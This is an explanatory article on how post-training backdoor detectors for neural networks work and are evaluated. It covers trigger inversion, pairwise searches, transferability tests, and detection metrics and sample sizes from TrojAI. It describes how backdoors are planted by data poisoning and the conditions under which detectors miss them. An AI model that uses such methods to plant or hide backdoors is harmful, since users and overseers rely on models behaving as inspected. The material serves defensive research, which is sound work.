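# How post-training backdoor detectors are evaluated: benchmarks, detection metrics and computational cost

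## What does a post-training backdoor detector do?

A post-training backdoor detector is a program that examines a trained neural network and estimates whether it contains a backdoor, a hidden rule planted by an attacker. A network with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. The detector works without the network's training data, and its user does not know what the trigger looks like. Most research on these detectors concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list.

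An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier for handwritten digits by stamping a small white square on the bottom right corner of some training images and changing their labels to 4. A network trained on the altered data still classifies an ordinary 7 correctly, but it classifies a 7 with the white square as a 4. Gu and colleagues introduced attacks of this kind in *BadNets* (2017). Wang, Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) with a square of four by four pixels. Their backdoored model assigned the chosen label to 99.9 percent of the stamped test images. Its accuracy on unstamped images was 98.5 percent, against 98.9 percent for a clean model (one with no planted trigger), so trying it on ordinary digits would have given no reason to suspect a backdoor.

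The target label is the label that the trigger forces, 4 in this example. The source labels are the true labels of the inputs on which the trigger works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs to which a backdoored model assigns the target label, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. Wang and colleagues altered 10 to 20 percent of the training images, but a backdoor can work at much lower rates. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) planted a working patch backdoor by altering 50 of the 50,000 training images (0.1 percent) in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with ten labels.

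Definitions of the success rate vary slightly. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) includes a backdoor with no fixed target, in which a Post-It note on a traffic sign makes the network misclassify the sign as either of the other two classes. The success rate for this backdoor is one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered images to accuracy on clean images.

Backdoors also differ in their source and target labels. An all-to-one backdoor, like the white square above, makes the model assign a single target label to inputs of every other label. A one-to-one backdoor has a single source label, so the square might turn a 7 into a 4 but is meant to leave other digits unaffected. In an all-to-all backdoor, each label has its own target, usually the next label up, so a stamped 3 becomes a 4. Gu and colleagues built a one-to-one backdoor for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, and even in the least successful,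 only 0.09 percent of triggered images were not classified as the target digit. *NNoculation* (2020) adds backdoors with several triggers, which may share one target label or each have their own.

### What the defender has and lacks

*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) groups defences by when they act. Before or during training, the defender still has the training set and tries to find and remove the altered examples. Once the model is in service, a defender can screen each input for a trigger. Post-training detection takes place between these two stages and checks the model as a whole. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an app on millions of phones, whose users never see the data used to train its classifier. Another example is an old system in critical infrastructure whose training data may no longer be available.

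Removing a backdoor is a separate task from detecting one. The method in *Fine-Pruning* deletes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor depends on them, and stops when accuracy on clean images falls too far. It does not determine whether the model had a backdoor, and Xiang and colleagues point out that it also deletes neurons from clean models.

A companion paper, *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020), sets out what the defender can use. The defender has the complete network, including its weights, and a small set of clean images of every label from an independent source. The defender doesn't have the training set and doesn't know the trigger, the target label, how many source labels there are or which ones they are. The clean set has to be small for the problem to make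 sense, because a defender with plenty of clean data could retrain the network and remove the backdoor without detecting it.

The number of labelled images available to the defender varies widely between papers. Xiang and colleagues used 100 images per label in their main experiments, and Yang and colleagues used 10. Wang and colleagues were less strict and ran their search on training images, though they report that test images worked about as well. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) assumes the defender has no labelled images. It examines CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, after an outside provider has adapted it to a customer's task. The defender has the model's weights, a list of possible target labels and about 1,000 unlabelled pictures from outside the task.

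### Verdict, target label and reconstructed trigger

At its most basic, a detector classifies a model as backdoored or clean. In Xiang and colleagues' scheme, the user certifies an unflagged model for use, but discards a flagged one and gets another from a more trustworthy source.

Many detectors also identify the target label. Xiang and colleagues argue in their work on visible triggers that this helps most when there is no replacement model, because the user can distrust that one label and perhaps keep relying on the others. In recent work, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) defines the goal as both deciding whether a model has a backdoor and identifying the target label, and Yang and colleagues count a detection as successful only if both are right.

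Some detectors also reconstruct the trigger by trigger inversion, an optimisation that searches for an input change that would act as a trigger for a given label. Retraining a model with the reconstructed trigger can weaken the backdoor. Wang and colleagues stamped reconstructed triggers on a fifth of a set of clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained each of six backdoored models on the set for one more pass. The attack success rate of the original triggers fell from above 97 percent to 6.7 percent or lower.

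### Neural Cleanse, step by step

Neural Cleanse, a detector built by Wang and colleagues, is the standard example of trigger inversion, and later detectors borrow much of its structure. Changing enough pixels can make a classifier give any image any label. For example, a good classifier will read a 4 if a whole 4 is pasted over a 7. The size of a pattern that forces a label can therefore be evidence of a backdoor, but its existence alone is not. A pattern that moves images of every other label to label t has to be fairly large in a clean model, whereas in a model with a backdoor to t, a pattern no bigger than the trigger is enough.

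Let δ(t) be the smallest change that sends images of all other labels to t, and let |T| be the size of the attacker's trigger. If t is the target label, then

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label i.

The inequality on the left holds whenever the trigger works on all images. The one on the right rests on the assumptions that attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice and that clean labels are hard to force.

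To estimate δ(t), the algorithm describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m. The pattern holds a colour for every pixel. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and sets how far the pattern covers the image there. At 0 the original pixel survives, and at 1 the pattern replaces it. An image x with the candidate trigger is then, pixel by pixel,

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

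For the label t, the algorithm looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m|

over the clean images x. Here f is the network and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network assigns label t with confidence. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its entries. A four-by-four square that fully covers its pixels has a norm of 16. The loss favours a trigger that works, the norm favours a small one, and the weight λ sets the balance. During the search the algorithm keeps adjusting λ so that the candidate sends more than 99 percent of the clean images to t. Because the mask can take fractional values, the optimiser can follow gradients and shrink it gradually.

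The algorithm repeats this search for every label, treating each in turn as the target, and produces one norm per label. These norms are the per-label scores, and the algorithm must then decide whether any of them is suspiciously low. To measure how far the scores normally spread, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the norms' distances from their median. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its norm from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation.

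Suppose the search on a ten-digit classifier gives these norms:

| Label | Norm | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 102 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 88 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 110 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 99 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 105 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 91 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 97 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 103 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 24 | 74 | 8.3 |

The two middle norms are 97 and 99, so the median is 98. The two middle distances from the median are 5 and 7, so the median absolute deviation is 6. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 8.9. Label 9 is 74 from the median, so its index is 74/8.9, or about 8.3. Neural Cleanse flags any label with an index above 2 and a norm below the median, since a large norm only means that the label is hard to force. Label 9 meets both conditions, so the method classifies the model as backdoored, with 9 as the target label.

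The constant 1.4826 converts the median absolute deviation of normally distributed values into their standard deviation. The index is therefore roughly a number of standard deviations, and about 95 percent of normally distributed values lie within two of the centre. The median works better than the mean here because the outlier hardly moves it. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same ten norms would put label 9 only 2.9 deviations out, because its value of 24 inflates the standard deviation.

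Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one, so the procedure classified every model correctly. It was less accurate at identifying the target label, and on a face classifier with 1,283 labels it flagged 23 other labels along with the true target.

The reconstructed triggers all worked, with attack success rates above 97.5 percent, but they did not always look like the originals. When the original was a white square, the reconstruction appeared in the right place and was usually a little smaller. On the digits, the reconstructed mask had a norm of 12, compared with 16 for the attacker's square. Two of the models came from a different attack, which designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons. For these models, the reconstruction appeared elsewhere in the image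 and was much smaller than the original, in one case with a norm of 311 against 3,481. Trigger inversion finds the smallest pattern that exploits the backdoor. That is enough to decide whether a model has a backdoor, but an investigator may learn little from it about the trigger the attacker used.

### Searching pair by pair

For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the model assign that label to images of every other label. If the attacker's trigger only makes the model classify automobiles as trucks, the pattern for "truck" must also work on frogs and ships, and the backdoor may be of little help. In that case, the pattern's norm is similar to the norms for other labels.

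The detector of Xiang and colleagues drops this requirement. For K labels, it runs one search for each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs of a source label s and a target label t, so ten labels take 90 searches, compared with ten for Neural Cleanse. Each search uses only clean images of s and looks for a single perturbation, a small amount to add to or subtract from each pixel, that is the same for all of these images. (Neural Cleanse instead replaces pixels through a mask.) The perturbation starts at zero and grows by gradient steps until the network assigns t to at least 80 percent of the images. The detector then records the perturbation's size, usually its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares).

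The comparison of scores is different too. The detector takes the reciprocal of each size, so that an easily forced pair gets a large number, and asks how surprising the largest is. For this it needs a null distribution, a model of how the numbers behave when nobody has planted anything. Xiang and colleagues assume at most one target label, which means that at most K − 1 pairs can belong to the backdoor. They set the K − 1 largest reciprocals aside and fit a Gamma distribution to the remaining (K − 1)² numbers. The fit allows for the fact that some of the numbers set aside may be innocent. If G(r) is the probability that one innocent pair has a reciprocal of at most r, and N = K(K − 1) is the number of pairs, the p-value of the largest observed reciprocal r is

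p = 1 − G(r)ᴺ.

If the p-value is below 0.05, the detector declares the model backdoored and reports the pair with the largest reciprocal as the source and target labels. The exponent corrects for the number of pairs, because the more pairs there are, the more likely one is to look extreme by chance. With 90 pairs, the largest reciprocal must lie beyond the 99.94th percentile of the fitted distribution for the detector to flag the model.

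Xiang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using 25 models of each kind. The figures for backdoored models are the shares that the detector flagged with the correct label or pair, and the figures for clean models are the shares that it passed as clean. Both columns show results for the basic configuration.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | Pairwise search |
|---|---|---|
| One source label, four altered pixels | 36% | 92% |
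| One source label, faint pattern over the whole image | 16% | 92% |
| Nine source labels, faint pattern over the whole image | 100% | 100% |
| Clean | 84% | 100% |

The inventors of one of the two methods produced these results, using the kind of trigger they designed it for. Neural Cleanse was at a disadvantage with nearly invisible perturbations, but the trigger type cannot explain the whole gap. The number of source labels made the difference between the second and third rows, which use the same kind of faint pattern at the same strength and almost the same number of poisoned images. Neural Cleanse went from 16 to 100 percent when the backdoor covered all nine possible sources.

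One-to-one backdoors can also affect images from labels other than the intended source. Xiang and colleagues found that a trigger planted to make a classifier label automobiles as trucks often made it mislabel other images as trucks too, an effect they call collateral damage. Whenever their detector reported the wrong source label, the trigger worked on images with that label more than 88 percent of the time. The source label a detector reports is therefore less informative than the target label.

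Wang and colleagues had foreseen the problem and proposed a pairwise version of Neural Cleanse, but they tested it on only one pair of digits. For triggers that are visible objects, such as a tennis ball in a photograph of a dog, Xiang and colleagues reverse the search by fixing the patch's size and scoring its effect. They optimise the contents of a small square region for each pair of labels and record the largest share of source images that it can make the model classify as the target label. They report a backdoor if that share exceeds a set threshold.

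### When no label stands out

An outlier test assumes that most labels are not backdoor targets and that the non-target labels have similar scores. Wang and colleagues state the first assumption explicitly.

Suppose an attacker has given each of the ten digits its own small trigger, and the search returns norms of 24, 27, 22, 30, 25, 28, 23, 24, 26 and 20. Each norm is about as strong a sign of a backdoor as the 24 in the earlier table. But the median is now 24.5 and the median absolute deviation is 2, so the smallest norm, 20, has an index of only 1.5, and Neural Cleanse flags nothing. The inversion has found a small trigger for all ten labels, but the comparison misses them because there is no clean label to compare them with.

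The test weakens well before half of the labels are targets, which is roughly its limit in principle, because the norms of clean labels also vary and each additional target widens the measured spread. On a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels, Wang and colleagues found detection very difficult once more than 8 labels had triggers. They could handle up to 3 of 10 labels on a digit classifier and 24 of 65 on one face dataset. In the traffic-sign models, the targets still had smaller norms than all the other labels, and a person who looked at the reconstructed triggers could have spotted them.

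An all-to-all backdoor with a single trigger poses another problem for detectors. 4 is the only digit that the trigger sends to 5, so the trigger is little help to a search for one pattern that sends every digit to 5. A pairwise search can find the shortcuts, which make up just 10 of the 90 pairs, but the null distribution of Xiang and colleagues assumes a single target label.

The anomaly index is uninformative when a classifier has only two labels, because both labels always get the same value. Their norms lie at the same distance from the median, and that distance is also the median absolute deviation, so each index is 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the norms are. Some ordinary tasks have only two labels, such as disease diagnosis and sorting reviews into positive and negative. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and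 Kesidis, 2022) handles such tasks by judging each label separately.

The procedure takes a clean image of one label and finds a minimal change that flips the network's decision. It then applies the same change to the other clean images of that label and counts how many also flip. It repeats the search from new random starting points, adding any newly flipped images to the count, until the count settles. The
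expected transferability (ET) is the share of other images flipped, averaged over every image used to start a search. In a clean model, a change found for one image seldom flips another, whereas in a backdoored model the trigger is a small change that flips nearly all of them.

The threshold is ½, and it follows from a short argument. Draw two images of the label at random. Let P(both) be the probability that each image's change flips the other image, and P(neither) the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases the transfer goes one way only, and by symmetry half of these count towards ET. Adding up gives

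ET = ½ + ½·(P(both) − P(neither)).

ET exceeds ½ exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. Whether this happens for target labels but not for non-target labels has to be tested empirically. Xiang and colleagues tested it on 45 two-label tasks drawn from CIFAR-10. When they searched for additive perturbations, they identified all 45 backdoored models and flagged none of the 45 clean ones. When they searched for patches, they again identified all 45 backdoored models but wrongly flagged 6 clean ones. In a ten-label model with three targets, the highest ET was 0.87, compared with 0 in a clean model.

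The other half of the assumption, that innocent labels score alike, also fails. Yang and colleagues describe labels so distinctive that they produce extreme scores in a clean model and cause a false alarm. In a backdoored model, such a label can score about as extremely as the real target and hide it. They also note that very low poisoning rates may leave a signal too weak to stand out. Their remedy, class subspace orthogonalization, suppresses each label's natural features during the search. Similar labels cause a related problem in the pairwise search. If a network already mistakes some images of s for t, a small change to the images will convert the rest, so Xiang and colleagues offer a correction that increases the measured size of the change to compensate for the existing confusion. Large triggers cause the opposite problem, because they make the target look like an innocent label. On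 traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, Wang and colleagues could no longer distinguish the target from innocent labels once the white square used as the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14.

### Other families of detector

Some detectors still run one search per label and then an outlier test. *CLIP-Inspector* does this for adapted CLIP models and limits how far the trigger may change any pixel. Maximum-margin detection also follows these steps, but it searches for a whole input that the network assigns to a label by the largest possible margin, so it needs no clean images.

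Weight analysis checks a model for a backdoor using statistics of its parameters, without running inputs through it. For example, *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (2022) factorises the network's weight matrices. Some methods use only the final layer's weights.

Another type of detector is a classifier trained on many example models, some backdoored and some clean, and then applied to the model under inspection. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, allowed this approach in a call for backdoor detectors. Xiang and colleagues object that a defender in practice has no such labelled examples and would have to train many networks for the same task to produce them.

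## How is it measured whether a detector tells backdoored models from clean ones?

Each test example for a backdoor detector is a whole model, which someone has to train, with or without a backdoor, before the detector can examine it. Adding test examples therefore takes much more work than it does for an image classifier, which can be tested on a few thousand extra images with little effort. TrojAI, a programme that IARPA ran to develop backdoor detectors, built its test sets from such models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists twelve rounds of testing in which the test sets held between 50 and 252 clean models.

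Some papers mix percentages of models with percentages of something else. According to one table in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target label in 16 percent of models, while a method called spectral signatures found 65 percent of altered training examples. The table therefore does not show which method is better at recognising backdoored models.

### Counting verdicts

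Suppose a detector gives each model a verdict of backdoored or clean. Let TP be the number of backdoored models it flags, FN the number of backdoored models it misses, FP the number of clean models it flags, and TN the number of clean models it passes. The usual measures are

true-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

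A true-positive rate does not count false alarms, so a detector that flags every model scores 100 percent. The rate is also an average over the attacks the researchers included, so a detector can score well by catching easy backdoors while missing all the hard ones.

The false-positive rate depends on which clean models are tested. *SecurityNet* (2023) tested three widely used detectors on publicly available models. One detector, which reconstructs triggers, had a far higher false-positive rate than its inventors had reported for the models in their own experiments. The researchers inspected the reconstructed triggers and confirmed that all these detections were false.

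Accuracy combines both kinds of error, but it depends on the mix of models. If 90 of 100 test models are clean, a detector that never flags anything is 90 percent accurate. F1 avoids this inflated score by leaving out the clean models that the detector passes. It is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and precision, which is the share of flagged models that are backdoored. But precision also depends on the mix, so an F1 from a test set with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models does not carry over to settings where backdoors are rare.

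### Scoring suspicion

Most detectors compute a suspicion score before they give a verdict, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. ROC-AUC is the area under this curve. It can also be calculated by pairing every backdoored model with every clean one:

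ROC-AUC = (pairs in which the backdoored model scores higher + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs.

Random guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The expected value does not depend on the proportion of backdoored models, which is an advantage over accuracy and F1. However, ROC-AUC does not show where in the ranking the mistakes occur. A detector that scores 90 percent of backdoored models above every clean model and the other 10 percent below every clean model has an ROC-AUC of 0.9. So does a detector that scores 10 percent of clean models above every backdoored model and the other 90 percent below every backdoored model. If the user can tolerate false alarms on only 1 percent of clean models, the first detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and the second catches none.

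Even a perfect ROC-AUC holds only for the kinds of model in the test set. In a TrojAI round on language models, the evaluators accepted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers had an attack success rate above 95 percent. Four teams' detectors reached an ROC-AUC of 1.0 on this set. When Reese and colleagues tested these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance. In a question-answering round, weaker triggers made much less difference, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

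Cross-entropy and the Brier score apply when a detector gives a probability p that a model is backdoored. Let y be 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Over N models,

cross-entropy = −(1/N) · Σ [y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − y)².

Lower values are better for both cross-entropy and the Brier score. A detector that gives every model a 0.5 probability of being backdoored has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693, and a Brier score of 0.25. Both measures depend on calibration as well as correct ranking. If a detector is calibrated, then about 80 percent of the models to which it gives a probability of 80 percent, for example, are backdoored.

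Cross-entropy and the Brier score differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being backdoored, that model adds 2.3 to the cross-entropy sum and 0.81 to the Brier sum. At 0.99 it adds 4.6 and 0.98, and at 1 it adds infinity and 1. A few confident errors can therefore produce a poor cross-entropy even when the detector does well on the other models. The Brier score has the opposite weakness, since it penalizes a wrong answer given with 99 percent confidence almost as much as one given with 99.99 percent.

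Results for a weight-analysis detector in the TrojAI report show how far ranking and calibration can diverge:

| TrojAI round | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

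The detector ranked models equally well in the language round and the second reinforcement-learning round, but its cross-entropy was two and a half times as high in the reinforcement-learning round. In the third malware round, it ranked models better than chance, but answering 0.5 every time would have given a lower cross-entropy. Reese and colleagues attribute the high values to occasional mistakes made with high confidence.

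### Why TrojAI changed its main metric

TrojAI first used cross-entropy as its main measure. *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) gives the programme's goal as ln(2)/2, or about 0.347, which is half the cross-entropy of a detector that always gives a probability of 0.5. A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of about 71 percent for every model would just meet this goal.

According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were reasonably accurate when any probability of at least 0.5 counted as a detection, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Teams spent considerable time adjusting the probabilities and soon learned to clip them, replacing extreme values with more moderate ones to avoid the harshest penalties.

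Clipping a detector's confidence can determine whether it meets the cross-entropy goal, even though its verdicts stay the same. Suppose a detector classifies 95 of 100 models correctly and reports the same confidence in every verdict. If that confidence is 99.99 percent, its cross-entropy is 0.46, which misses the goal. At 99.9 percent, the cross-entropy is 0.346, which narrowly meets it. At 95 percent, which matches the detector's accuracy, it falls to 0.20.

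The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure in order to focus on how well detectors separate backdoored models from clean ones. (In their chapter on lessons learned, Reese and colleagues describe the change as a move to using both measures.)

An experiment by Huster and Ekwedike supports treating calibration separately from ranking. Their detector finds a small change that makes a model misclassify one image, then measures how often the same change works on other images. They trained 40 small classifiers of clothing pictures, half of them backdoored, and used a few models with known status to convert this rate into a probability that a model is backdoored. When they made this calibration set ten times larger, the cross-entropy fell from 0.382 to 0.275, but the ROC-AUC stayed at 0.962 because the conversion didn't change the order of the models. This kind of conversion can therefore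 improve poor calibration with only a few examples, but it can't improve a poor ranking.

ROC-AUC measures only how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, but a user usually has one model and has to decide whether to deploy it. A detector could give every backdoored model a probability of 0.02 and every clean model 0.01. Its ROC-AUC would be perfect, but a user who flagged models above 0.5 would miss every backdoor. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) report both ROC-AUC and cross-entropy in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, and call cross-entropy the strictly more difficult measure. Zero cross-entropy guarantees a perfect ranking, but a detector can rank models perfectly and still have a very bad cross-entropy. For someone choosing a detector, the most useful figure is often the true-positive rate at a stated, low false-positive rate,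 if the researchers fixed the threshold before they saw the test models.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest approach is a fixed rule. Neural Cleanse flags an anomaly index above 2, and the transferability test for two-label tasks uses a threshold of ½. One check in *Lie Detector* (2025) retrains a suspicious model and flags it if the attack success rate falls by more than 20 percent. A fixed rule needs no example models, but its error rates can differ from what its inventor expected. Xiang and colleagues attribute many of the ½ threshold's misses to the search before it, which sometimes recovers a pattern unrelated to the attacker's trigger.

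Some fixed rules have a nominal false-positive rate. Maximum-margin detection, introduced in *MM-BD* (2022), flags a model when its p-value is below 0.05, which in theory gives a 5 percent false-positive rate. The actual rate depends on how well the null distribution is estimated, and on CIFAR-10 the method estimates it from only nine values. *MM-BD* reports false detections on CIFAR-10 and recommends a stricter significance level for users who need fewer, though this moderately lowers the true-positive rate.

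A researcher can also tune the threshold on example models. If these include backdoored models, the defender is looking for more models like them rather than for an unknown attack. The effect depends on how much the detector learns from the examples. When Huster and Ekwedike calibrated their single score on models with one type of trigger and tested it on another, 9 of 12 combinations still met TrojAI's cross-entropy goal. Other detectors learn far more from the examples, such as one by Huster and colleagues that trains a classifier on the 1,000 most informative weights. TrojAI's evaluators tested for overfitting by comparing results on the released training models with results on models they had kept back. In the fourth round, three successive submissions from one team did very well on the training models and poorly on the others.

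Using only clean examples can also mislead if they are too similar to one another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector whose published false-positive rate came entirely from models trained with one recipe. When the researchers trained two clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, both scored 5 to 6 percent above the threshold, so the detector wrongly flagged them. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the detector flagged none of the six clean models in their test, down from two. However, their threshold for one family of language models was still based on a single clean model.

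*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) replaces tuning with a statistical bound. The detector takes one correctly classified image of each label, adds random noise to it many times and records how often the model gives each label. It then averages each label's frequency over the images and uses the largest average as the model's score. In a clean model with K labels, the score should be close to 1/K. A backdoor with a small, robust trigger raises this score because the model gives many of the noisy images the target label.

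To learn what scores are normal, the defender trains N clean "shadow" models on a small set of clean data and scores each of them. The p-value of the inspected model is

q = (number of shadow models that score at least as high) / (N + 1),

and the detector flags the model if q is at most α, usually 0.05. With 99 shadow models, it raises an alarm if no more than five score as high as the inspected model.

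The bound on the false-positive rate requires clean models in the field to score no higher, as a group, than the shadow models. Xiang and colleagues argue that this generally holds because the shadow models are trained on less data, which tends to raise their scores. High-scoring shadow models also make the detector miss more backdoors, so the defender may discard the m highest scores. Discarding them weakens the guarantee, and the upper bound on the false-positive rate approaches α + (1 − α)·m/N as the number of shadow models, N, grows. With α at 0.05 and a fifth of the scores discarded, the bound is 24 percent, although Xiang and colleagues observed false-positive rates between 0 and 10 percent on four image datasets.

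The method also specifies which attacks it is certain to catch. Let Δ be the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the test images, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and π the lowest probability that a triggered image still receives the target label after the noise. If s is the threshold score from the shadow models and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, detection is guaranteed when

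Δ < σ·[Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)].

For example, with s at 0.5 and π at 0.95, the method is certain to detect any trigger whose changes are smaller than 1.64σ. For small random-pattern triggers on CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues detected 98 percent of backdoored models and could guarantee detection of all of these. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with more labels, they detected 72 percent and could guarantee detection of only 40 percent. The guarantee applies to a class of attacks, and a defender, who does not know the trigger, cannot use it to certify that a particular unflagged model is clean. It also does not cover backdoors with several triggers or targets.

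### When backdoored models are rare

Test sets usually contain many backdoored models, but a company that screens downloads may encounter very few. Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 97.17 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.95 percent, and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 97 | 3 | 100 |
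| Clean | 949 | 98,951 | 99,900 |

The detector flags 1,046 models, of which 97 have a backdoor, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are correct. In general, if r is the share of all models that are backdoored,

precision = r·TPR / [r·TPR + (1 − r)·FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the same detector would have a precision of 99 percent. Its F1 would be 0.98 there, compared with 0.17 in the table. Its accuracy in the table is 99.05 percent, which is lower than the 99.9 percent of a detector that never flags anything.

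The detector could still serve as a first screen before a slower inspection. A flagged model is about 93 times as likely to have a backdoor as one chosen at random, and only about one in 35,000 of the models that pass has one. Running the same detector again would help less, because a clean model that is flagged once will probably be flagged again. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

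Base rates also affect calibrated probabilities. A detector calibrated on a set in which half the models have backdoors will give probabilities that are far too high when only one model in 1,000 has one. The user can correct them, but only with an estimate of how common backdoors are.

### How many models are enough?

Suppose a detector flags all ten backdoored models in a test. The observed true-positive rate is 100 percent, but a detector with a true rate of 69 percent would get ten out of ten with probability 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5 percent. This is the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval, so the interval runs from 69 to 100 percent. Perfect results on larger sets narrow it slowly:

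| Models, all judged correctly | Lower end for the true-positive rate | Upper end for the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 50 | 93% | 7% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |
| 250 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

The middle column applies to tests on backdoored models and the right-hand column to tests on clean ones. To support a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, a detector would need to raise no false alarms on about 3,700 clean models, almost 15 times as many as in the largest of the twelve TrojAI test sets. In the learning-rate experiment, there were no false alarms on the six clean models after the correction, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 46 percent.

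The same caution applies to rankings in published tables. In one comparison on image classifiers in *Lie Detector*, the detection rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent and the false-positive rates all multiples of 5 percent, which would be consistent with 40 backdoored and 20 clean models per setting. If so, detection rates of 97.5 and 100 percent would differ by one model.

Repeating a test does not add models. If a researcher runs a detector with five random seeds on each of ten backdoored models, the result is 50 verdicts on ten models. The seeds show how much the verdict depends on chance within the detector, such as the starting point of its search. They do not show how it would perform on an eleventh model. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same model, the effective sample size is approximately

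50 / (1 + 4ρ).

When a detector gives five verdicts on each of ten models, the effective sample size is 50 only if the verdicts on the same model are unrelated. It falls to about 17 if their correlation is 0.5, and to ten if the detector always gives the same model the same verdict. It is safer to average the five results for each model and treat the ten averages as the sample.

Resampling raises a similar problem. Reese and colleagues compared a combination of 17 TrojAI detectors with a combination of five by drawing 1,000 random subsamples of the models. The larger combination had lower average cross-entropy, with a 95 percent interval for the difference of 0.0004 to 0.0014. The interval is narrow because it describes the average of 1,000 draws from one collection, so it understates the uncertainty about newly trained models. Reese and colleagues note that the difference may have little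 practical importance.

Separately trained models may not be fully independent, because models fine-tuned from the same source tend to have similar weights. TrojAI's evaluators therefore trained models from random starting weights where they could. This was impractical for large language models, so all of the models in the rounds that used them were fine-tuned.

### Clean models with unplanned triggers

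The false-positive rate includes every alarm on a clean model, but ordinary training can leave a clean model with weaknesses that resemble a backdoor. Reese and colleagues give the example of an aerial-photo classifier that has learned to associate playing fields with schools. Someone could build a soccer field on a military base to make the classifier mistake the base for a school. A detector that flagged this classifier would have found a real weakness, but TrojAI would count the alarm as false because nobody had planted a trigger. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies intent.

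To find out how often this happens, they looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. In 9 of 12 rounds, 4 to 14 percent of the clean models met this condition. These models tended to have had more adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it, and in some rounds many of them shared a training dataset. These patterns were not consistent, and they do not prove that the models had natural triggers. The detectors may instead have been less accurate on models trained with unfamiliar methods or data.

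Researchers disagree about how serious natural triggers are. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) concludes that they are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as planted ones. Reese and colleagues optimised patches to fool traffic-sign classifiers, using small patches on the sign to imitate planted triggers. After they excluded patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, no small patch succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. They concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to be distorting the programme's metrics.

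Part of the disagreement may be about how large a change counts as a trigger. In the same experiment, patches of 48 by 48 pixels in the corner of a 256-by-256 image, just 3.5 percent of its area, had consistently high success rates, even on clean models. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels in the same corner typically worked less than 20 percent of the time.

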